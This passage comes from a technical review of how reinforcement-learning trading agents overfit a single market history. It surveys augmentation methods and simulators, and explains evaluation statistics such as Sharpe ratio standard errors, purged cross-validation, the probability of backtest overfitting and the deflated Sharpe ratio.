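| Tuned PPO with CATE | −5.0 | −4.9 | 0.1 |

On a sale worth $1 million, CASH improved PPO's test result by about $730, and CATE improved it by about $770. The agent with the all-knowing teacher had almost the best training score but one of the worst test scores, so it matters which information about the future guides the training. Compressing the market data with a standard statistical method, without predicting the future, gave PPO a test cost of 0.9, which was better than with no compression but much worse than with CASH.

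The gains also appeared with data from summer 2021, where CASH cut PPO's gap from 5.0 to 0.9. In a cryptocurrency test lasting about five weeks, DQN lost money and both new methods made a profit.

Three months of data from 100 stocks contain roughly 48,000 separate half-hours, more than the number of levels needed to close the generalisation gap in CoinRun, but these half-hours come from only about 60 trading days. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the training period to six months, the test cost went from 5.9 to 6.2 for plain DQN and from 0.0 to −0.8 for DQN with CATE. They conclude that more data alone doesn't solve overfitting. But these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and doubling is a small increase compared with the hundredfold range in their artificial task.

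### Rearranging the record

In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an agent to divide money among shares, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. They point out that the agent meets almost the same trajectory in every episode because its choices don't move prices. When new history is unavailable, researchers can shuffle the existing data.

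Their remedy is a circular block bootstrap. It joins the end of the training record to its beginning, copies long blocks from random starting points and combines them into a new record of the same length. The program drew a new record every ten episodes and also kept training on the original. Blocks covering 70–90% of the record worked best because they preserved slow patterns in the market.

With blocks that long, however, two are enough to fill a new record. Some stretches appear twice and others drop out, but except at the few joins between pieces, each day follows the same day as in the real history.

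The bootstrap lowered training scores, as one would expect if it made memorising harder. It helped on new data only when combined with a gradual increase in trading costs during training. Agents with the bootstrap alone did worse on the test than agents with both. The full method had higher annual returns than the 60/40 mix in all three test periods (6.4% against 5.6%, 12.8% against 10.5%, and −0.7% against −2.6%). The method's returns are averages over 20 agents per period, but all 20 faced the same prices, so there are still only three test periods.

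### Adding artificial price paths

A generator can produce price paths that never occurred. In *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models*, Gao, Zha and Zhou (2026) trained a diffusion model to produce the next price change from the current price and time. Repeating this step gives a whole path.

They began with 40 "real" paths, each half a year long, that were themselves simulated from a formula with a constant trend and volatility. This allowed them to test the agents on 100,000 further paths from the same formula. They repeated the experiment with 21 combinations of trend and volatility:

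| Artificial paths added to the 40 | Average gain in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 5.3% |
| 360 | 5.3% |

The benefit stopped growing once there were as many artificial paths as original ones. Gao and colleagues say the generated paths contain no more information than the originals, and suggest that they help by letting the agent practise in more varied scenarios. The experiment is also a favourable case, because the 40 paths were independent and the market never changed.

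The researchers then used the real S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They divided the years 1990 to 2009 into 40 separate half-years for training and tested agents on the 20 half-years from 2010 to 2019, retraining after each one. With a target return of 10% per half-year, agents trained on the separate half-years had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45. The ratio was 2.61 for agents trained on overlapping half-years with random starting days, and 3.10 for agents trained on the separate half-years plus artificial paths.

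That gain is larger than the one in the simulation, but the evidence for it is weaker. The agents trained with artificial paths saw twice as many paths per round of training as the others, and all the test results come from one decade in which holding the index returned an average of 5.7% per half-year. The artificial paths barely helped a conventional strategy that estimates the market's trend and volatility and puts them into a formula. With a target of 20%, that strategy went bankrupt in August 2011 with or without them.

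### When the agent's own orders move the price

Shuffled and generated price paths still leave out the market's reaction to the agent. *LOB-Bench* (2025) tests programs that simulate the limit order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at stated prices. It notes that the assumption behind replaying past data holds only for small orders with enough time between them. Zhang and colleagues' execution simulator charges the agent for using up the best offers but assumes that the book refills before the next decision.

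In *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data*, Ragel and Challet (2024) tried to use historical data to simulate how the market would react to an agent's orders. Their agent is a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. When its order would change the order book, the program searches the same day's data for a moment when the book was in a similar state and other traders' orders changed it in the same way, then continues the replay from there.

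They trained agents on one of four days of trading in a French energy stock and tested them on the other three. These are the average gains per decision:

| Training | Tested with ordinary replay | Tested with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Replay with jumps | 6.1 | 13.2 |

In each kind of test, agents trained with the same kind of replay gained more than the others, so the treatment of price impact changes what an agent learns. Ragel and Challet argue that ordinary replay makes market making look harder than it is. The higher gains in replay with jumps aren't enough to show this, because that replay might be too easy and no agent traded in a real market. Replay with jumps matches only the gap between the best prices and which side has more shares on offer. It also adds no new days of data. Agents trained with jumps gained 18.6 on their own training day but 13.2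 on other days, while with ordinary replay the two figures were almost equal.

### Learned market simulators

Another option is to train a network on recorded orders and have it generate the market activity that follows each of the agent's orders. *TradeFM* (2026) proposes using such a model to train execution agents. Whether this works depends on how the simulated market reacts to the agent's orders. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), when a simulator had no information about the recent balance of buying and selling, its price rose steadily in response to a series of orders and then levelled off. Adding that information made the response more realistic.

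Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, measured this reaction in five neural simulators, using five US stocks. They fed each simulator a large order split into 100 small ones. In real markets, the average price change $I$ from a large order of size $Q$ roughly follows

$$I(Q) = \sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.5,$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, $V$ is the daily trading volume and $Y$ is a constant. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far.

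All five simulators reacted to the orders on every stock, although they were trained only to predict the next piece of recorded data. But their exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so quadrupling the order would multiply the price change by between 2.4 and 5.4. Real prices also fall back to between half and two-thirds of their peak change once the buying stops, and the simulated prices did not. An agent trained in these simulators could learn to avoid large orders more than it should, and would have no reason to wait for prices to fall back. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that policies can exploit flaws in a simulator or its cost model and then fail badly on new data.

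Running more simulations doesn't make up for a short record. Nigmatulin and colleagues treat trading days, not simulation runs, as the independent samples. When they used fewer than five of their 20 days, the estimated range for the exponent was often narrower than with all 20, but it contained the full-sample value only 40–68% of the time.

### Conditions the record doesn't contain

A regime is a period in which a market behaves in a characteristic way, such as a long rise or a financial crisis. Suppose a crisis starts in any given year with probability 10%, independently of other years. The chance that a ten-year record contains no crisis is then $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. A generator fitted to a record without a crisis has no data on how prices behave in one, and generating a million years of prices would not supply it.

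Researchers sometimes deliberately leave out such periods. Théate and Ernst started their data in 2012 partly because a shorter period was less likely to contain major shifts that would disrupt training. This may make learning easier, but the agent gets no practice with events like the 2008 crisis.

An agent trained on a record that includes earlier crises may still be unprepared for the next one. In the test period that included the pandemic, Karzanov and colleagues' agents lost 26.6% from peak to trough on average, compared with 21.6% for the 60/40 mix, although they earned a higher return overall.

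Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, try to train a trading agent for conditions outside the historical record. Their generator produces prices from economic indicators such as interest rates and inflation. During training, an opponent shifts these indicators away from their historical values to make the agent lose money, and the agent learns to do as well as it can in the resulting markets. On nine exchange-traded funds, the method earned more with less risk than nine alternatives.

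This can produce combinations of conditions that never occurred together, much as a level generator can combine familiar values of friction and gravity in new ways. But the market generator learned how prices respond to interest rates from history. If the opponent sets a rate far outside the recorded range, the generator must extrapolate, and there are no recorded prices at that rate to check the results against.

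## How can a trading agent be tested when there is only one history?

A researcher can test a maze agent on a thousand newly generated mazes. A trading agent's test data has to come from the same market history as its training data, so the agent can't learn from any year that the researcher sets aside for testing. Even several years of data make a small test, because trading returns are noisy.

### The Sharpe ratio and its error

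Researchers often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, define the annual ratio as

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average return above that of a safe investment such as a government note, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these excess returns, and $q$ is the number of returns per year. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 0.03% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95%, has an annual ratio of about 0.5.

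A backtest gives only an estimate of the true ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, and the test lasts $y$ years, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1 + \text{SR}^2/2q}{y}.$$

With daily returns, $\text{SR}^2/2q$ is close to zero, so the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Recording returns every minute increases $q$ but not $y$, so it barely reduces the error.

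| Length of test | Standard error | Two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A true ratio of 0.5 is therefore two standard errors above zero only after 16 years. Even then, the estimate would be below that threshold half the time, because it is as likely to come out below 0.5 as above. It takes about 32 years for the estimate to exceed the threshold four times out of five.

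Comparing two strategies on the same days can be more precise, since both go through the same rallies and crashes. If their returns have a correlation of $\rho$ and both Sharpe ratios are low, the standard error of the difference between the ratios over $y$ years is about $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/y}$. The PPO agents of Karzanov and colleagues had Sharpe ratios of 0.86, 0.84 and −0.01 in three test periods, compared with 0.80, 0.87 and −0.18 for the standard mix of shares and bonds, an average lead of 0.07. Even if the three periods had lasted 15 years in total and the correlation had been 0.95, the standard error would be 0.08, so the lead could easily be luck.

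### Why random days make a bad test set

Researchers can split generated levels at random into training and test sets because the levels are independent of each other, but neighbouring days in a market are not. If a random 20% of days go into the test set, about 96% of them will be next to a training day. An agent that looks at the last 30 days of prices sees almost the same input on a test day as on the training day next to it.

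Rewards can leak information too. Karzanov and colleagues reward their agent according to returns over the following 14 business days. With a random split, the reward for a training day would often depend on returns from nearby test days. They avoid this by dividing the record into successive periods and calculating training rewards without any returns from after the end of the training data.

A random split also lets the agent learn from events that came after the test day, which no trader could have done. And because an agent carries its holdings from one day to the next, scattered days don't form an episode it could have traded.

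### Splitting the record in time order

The simplest valid design is to train the agent on earlier years and test it on later ones. This keeps future data out of training but tests the agent on only one period. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026), for example, compared several algorithms on data from 2019 and 2020. The top three had Sharpe ratios of 1.38, 1.37 and 1.33, each with a standard error of about 0.7, so the test can't establish which of them is best.

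Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2015), raise further objections to a single held-out period. The researcher usually knows how markets behaved in those years and may design the strategy accordingly, even without meaning to. Holding out the most recent years also removes from training the data most likely to resemble the future. They cite a rule of thumb that holding out data requires at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

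Walk-forward testing repeats the train-test split. The agent trains on one window and trades in the next, then the researcher moves both windows forward and retrains it. This resembles how a firm would use the agent, and it can cover several market conditions. But it tests a series of retrained policies rather than one policy, and all the test windows still come from one history.

*Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025) used two years of data for training and one for testing on each of five stocks. Buying and holding or following recent price trends generally earned more than PPO, but with larger swings. *SHARP* (2026), which tests language-model traders, used three separate walk-forward windows and describes its results as directional evidence rather than claiming statistical significance.

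### Cross-validation with gaps

In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the record into $k$ blocks and uses each in turn as the test set, training the agent on the rest. However, the training blocks next to the test block can leak information about it.

Purging removes training days whose data overlap with the test block. Suppose an agent's input covers the last 60 days, its training reward depends on the next 14, and the test block runs from day 500 to day 599. The researcher drops the 14 days before the block because their rewards depend on returns inside it. The researcher also drops about 60 days after the block because their inputs include prices from it. Some researchers add an extra gap, called an embargo, in case effects last longer.

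Combinatorial cross-validation tests on several blocks at a time. With five blocks and two in each test set, there are ten possible splits, and every block appears in four of the test sets. This shows how the agent copes with different combinations of past market conditions, but it doesn't create new conditions. Purging doesn't remove all leakage, because in most splits the agent still trains on some years that came after the test period. The results are evidence of how well a training method works across the historical record, but they don't simulate what a trader could have earned.

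### Other assets, invented futures and live trading

Testing an agent on assets it was not trained on can show whether it has memorised particular price series. But if the test covers the same dates as the training data, the agent may recognise a crash that hit every stock at once. Testing on new assets over a later period prevents this. Correlated returns limit how much extra assets add to a test, as they do in training. Two years of data on 30 stocks with an average correlation of 0.3 give about as much information as six years on one stock.

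Artificial prices can be used for testing as well as training. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FORESIGHT-9*, wrote nine possible futures that branch off in July 2026 and run to the end of 2035. Each has its own crisis, such as a sovereign debt crisis or a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. They tested four trading agents in all nine futures, using two agent designs, each run with two language models.

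They also froze each agent's policy and replayed it on the real years from 2020 to 2026, which the agents had already learned from. The replay ranking was close to the reverse of the rankings in the invented futures, with a median rank correlation of −0.8. With only four agents, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance one time in six, and the nine futures are not independent tests because they share the same agents and starting history.

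Comparing the agents with simple trading rules is more informative. Regularly rebalancing to equal weights across all 15 assets beat 31 of the 36 runs, so profits in most runs were not evidence of skill. In the blockade scenario, one agent kept earning high returns after its collection of trading signals had collapsed and its holdings had drifted towards equal weights.

These futures are stress tests rather than forecasts. AI agents drafted the scenarios, and the program that filled in daily prices did not match how real assets move together. Bailey and colleagues note that any model used to generate prices may itself be overfitted or may lack features that matter to the strategy.

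Live trading is the only test on data that nobody has seen, and it includes the market's real reaction to the agent's orders. Researchers can get some of the same benefit by publishing a strategy before the test data exists. Bailey and colleagues commend Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would report its results six months later. This prevents tuning on the test data, but a six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.4.

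### The best of many worthless strategies

So far, the calculations assume that the researcher tested one strategy. Usually there were many, and the published one is the best. If $N$ independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, Bailey and colleagues show that the highest ratio in a backtest of $y$ years is, on average, about

$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad m_N = 0.423\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/eN).$$

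$m_N$ approximates the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve, $e \approx 2.718$, 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus that constant. Solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best worthless strategy averages a chosen ratio:

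| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year | Expected best ratio, 5 years | Minimum length for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 years |

A researcher who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. Five years is therefore the minimum backtest length for 45 trials, but even then the best ratio would exceed 1 by luck about 44% of the time. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition.

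They also demonstrate the problem on about four years of random prices. A search through 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction found a monthly trading rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. Many of the rules were nearly identical, so the search made fewer than 8,800 independent attempts. On average, the best of 100 independent attempts would have a ratio of about 1.27.

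### Seeds and settings are trials

In reinforcement learning, each combination of hyperparameters and random seed can produce a different policy. A researcher who tries ten learning rates with five seeds each and reports the best run has made 50 trials. If the policies were worthless and independent, the best would still have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.3 in a one-year test. Averaging the five seeds before choosing a learning rate reduces the number of trials to ten. Similar policies make similar trades, so the effective number of trials is often lower.

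*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the random seed. One of its comparison methods, which uses PPO to search for trading signals, produced Sharpe ratios of 1.33, −0.54 and −3.06 from three seeds with the same settings and test period. Reporting only the first seed would have made the method look successful, even though it lost money on average. The paper's own method scored 1.87, but that result comes from one seed.

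Running a trading agent with more random seeds measures the variation in training but doesn't add market history. *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization* (2026) evaluated every model with 30 seeds over 480 trading days, and the standard error from market luck is still about 0.7.

### Correcting for the search

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, adjusts for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It starts with the ratio that luck would be expected to produce,

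$$\text{SR}_0 = m_N\sqrt{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials and $m_N$ is the average maximum defined above. It then calculates

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left[\frac{(\text{SR} - \text{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\,\text{SR} + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\text{SR}^2}}\right].$$

$\Phi$ converts a point on the normal curve back into a probability. $T$ is the number of returns, $g_3$ is their skewness (negative when large losses are more common than large gains) and $g_4$ is their kurtosis (higher when extreme returns are more common). The ratios in this formula are per period, not annual. A result near 1 means luck is an unlikely explanation.

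Suppose the best of 45 independent trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the ratios vary across trials as they would by chance. $\text{SR}_0$ is then 1.0 in annual terms, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.87. Without the correction for multiple trials, the same calculation would give more than 0.999. A researcher who requires 0.95 would therefore accept the strategy only if they left out the correction.

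The correction depends on an honest value of $N$, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. Their other measure, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), uses the returns of all the strategies tried:

1. Put the returns in a table with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. Use half the blocks to select the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio.
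4. Find that strategy's rank among all $N$ strategies in the other half.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870.

The PBO is the share of these splits in which the selected strategy ranks at or below the median in the other half. If selection is no better than picking at random, the PBO should be around 50%. It was 55% for the trading rules on random prices, and fell to 13% when the researchers added a real monthly pattern to the prices.

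This procedure tests the choice between strategies, not the training of each one, so a reinforcement-learning agent's returns should come from days it didn't train on. Otherwise, an agent that memorised the whole record could rank highly in both halves.

A low PBO also doesn't mean that a strategy will make money, because one strategy can consistently be the best of several that all lose money. The PBO can be high even when every strategy is profitable, if they are all about equally good. Leaving failed attempts out of the table makes the PBO too low. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) addresses this by recording every strategy that a language model tries during its search and including them all in the calculation.

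### Testing cryptocurrency agents for overfitting

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, applied the PBO to agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each of three algorithms, using ten combinatorial splits of 87 days of five-minute data. They also trained PPO with two more conventional validation methods. They rejected agents with a PBO of 10% or more, then tested all of them on the next 58 days, when the market crashed twice:

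| Strategy | PBO | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, combinatorial splits | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold cross-validation | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| TD3, combinatorial splits | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| SAC, combinatorial splits | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of each currency | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but only one agent's results clearly support this. TD3 passed the test for probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) but lost almost as much as SAC, which failed it. PPO with five-fold cross-validation had the lowest PBO but did worse than PPO with a single validation period.

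The agents also relied on information from the test period. They sold everything when a volatility index rose above 90, a threshold that came from averaging the index over the two crashes in that period. All but one of the agents still lost more than a portfolio that started with equal amounts of each currency. Even without this leak, a 58-day test couldn't show much, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from it has a standard error of about 2.5.

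### Missing standards in trading studies

Théate and Ernst observed in 2020 that trading research had no common framework for evaluation. Researchers usually defined their own, with an obvious bias, and often left out trading costs. Felizardo, Costa and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022) and warned that newcomers to the field could fail to follow standards.

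Testing practice still varies widely. *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization* repeats its training carefully but charges no transaction costs. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) keeps its data in strict time order but reports no significance tests for its comparisons. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) concludes that agents can learn to time the market for Tesla shares. Its best agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.44, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding, but this was the best result from several algorithms on one stock in one test period.

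As a baseline, *SHARP* simulated 1,000 traders that bought and sold at random, at a cost of 0.05% per trade. They lost 8.0% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of −0.85. Like the score of random play in Procgen, this shows what an agent without skill would achieve under the same rules. An agent that breaks even may therefore have learned something, though possibly only to trade less often.

### Language models that already know the test years

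A pretrained language model adds another leak, because its pretraining data may cover the test period. A model pretrained on data up to 2025 could have learned that shares crashed in March 2020 and recovered soon afterwards. Splitting the price data by date doesn't remove that information from the model.

Luo and colleagues give this kind of leakage as one reason not to judge trading agents by past prices alone. The safest historical test uses only prices from after the model's pretraining data ends. For a recent model, that may leave a year or less of prices, and a one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.

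### What one history can support

One history can provide good reasons to reject a policy, such as profit that disappears after realistic costs, profit with only one seed in five, or returns that are repeatedly worse than equal weighting. A disappointing return in a single test is weaker evidence, because a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 24% chance of doing worse than the safe investment over two years.

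Historical data can also help compare policies under the conditions it covers, especially if one policy leads by a wide margin in several separate periods. But if the test years include only one crash, they give only one example of how the policies behave in crashes.

One history can't establish that a policy has a small advantage or show how it will perform in conditions that never occurred. None of the statistical corrections solves this. Bailey and colleagues point out that the PBO reflects a major market change only if the change is in the data. A replay of past prices also can't show how the market would have reacted to large orders.

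### When a weak result may still be worth trading

Practitioners can reply that investors need a bet with a positive expected return, whose size they can limit, rather than the level of proof a scientific journal might require. In this view, the sensible response to a doubtful backtest is to discount its results. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) gives a method for calculating how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio, given the number of tests behind it.

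How large the discount should be depends on how often such strategies work. Suppose the true ratios of all the strategies a firm tries are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of them shows a ratio of 1 over five years, the best estimate of its true ratio is

$$1 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1/5} \approx 0.56.$$

If the standard deviation is only 0.2, because most of the strategies are close to worthless, the estimate falls to 0.17. The same backtest could justify an investment at one firm but not at another, where trading costs might use up the whole advantage.

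A firm can also combine strategies. Nine independent strategies with true ratios of 0.5, given equal shares of the risk, have a combined ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would be two standard errors above zero after less than two years, while each strategy alone would need 16 years. The benefit shrinks if the strategies tend to lose money at the same time.

The reply is reasonable for small positions in strategies whose developers have counted their trials. Bailey and colleagues themselves suspect that many successful backtests combine a real insight with some overfitting. They worry that an inflated Sharpe ratio encourages investors to borrow too much. They also show that a strategy chosen for its past success can do worse than zero if gains tend to reverse. For example, if two strategies have the same average return over the whole record, the one that leads in the first half must trail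 in the second.
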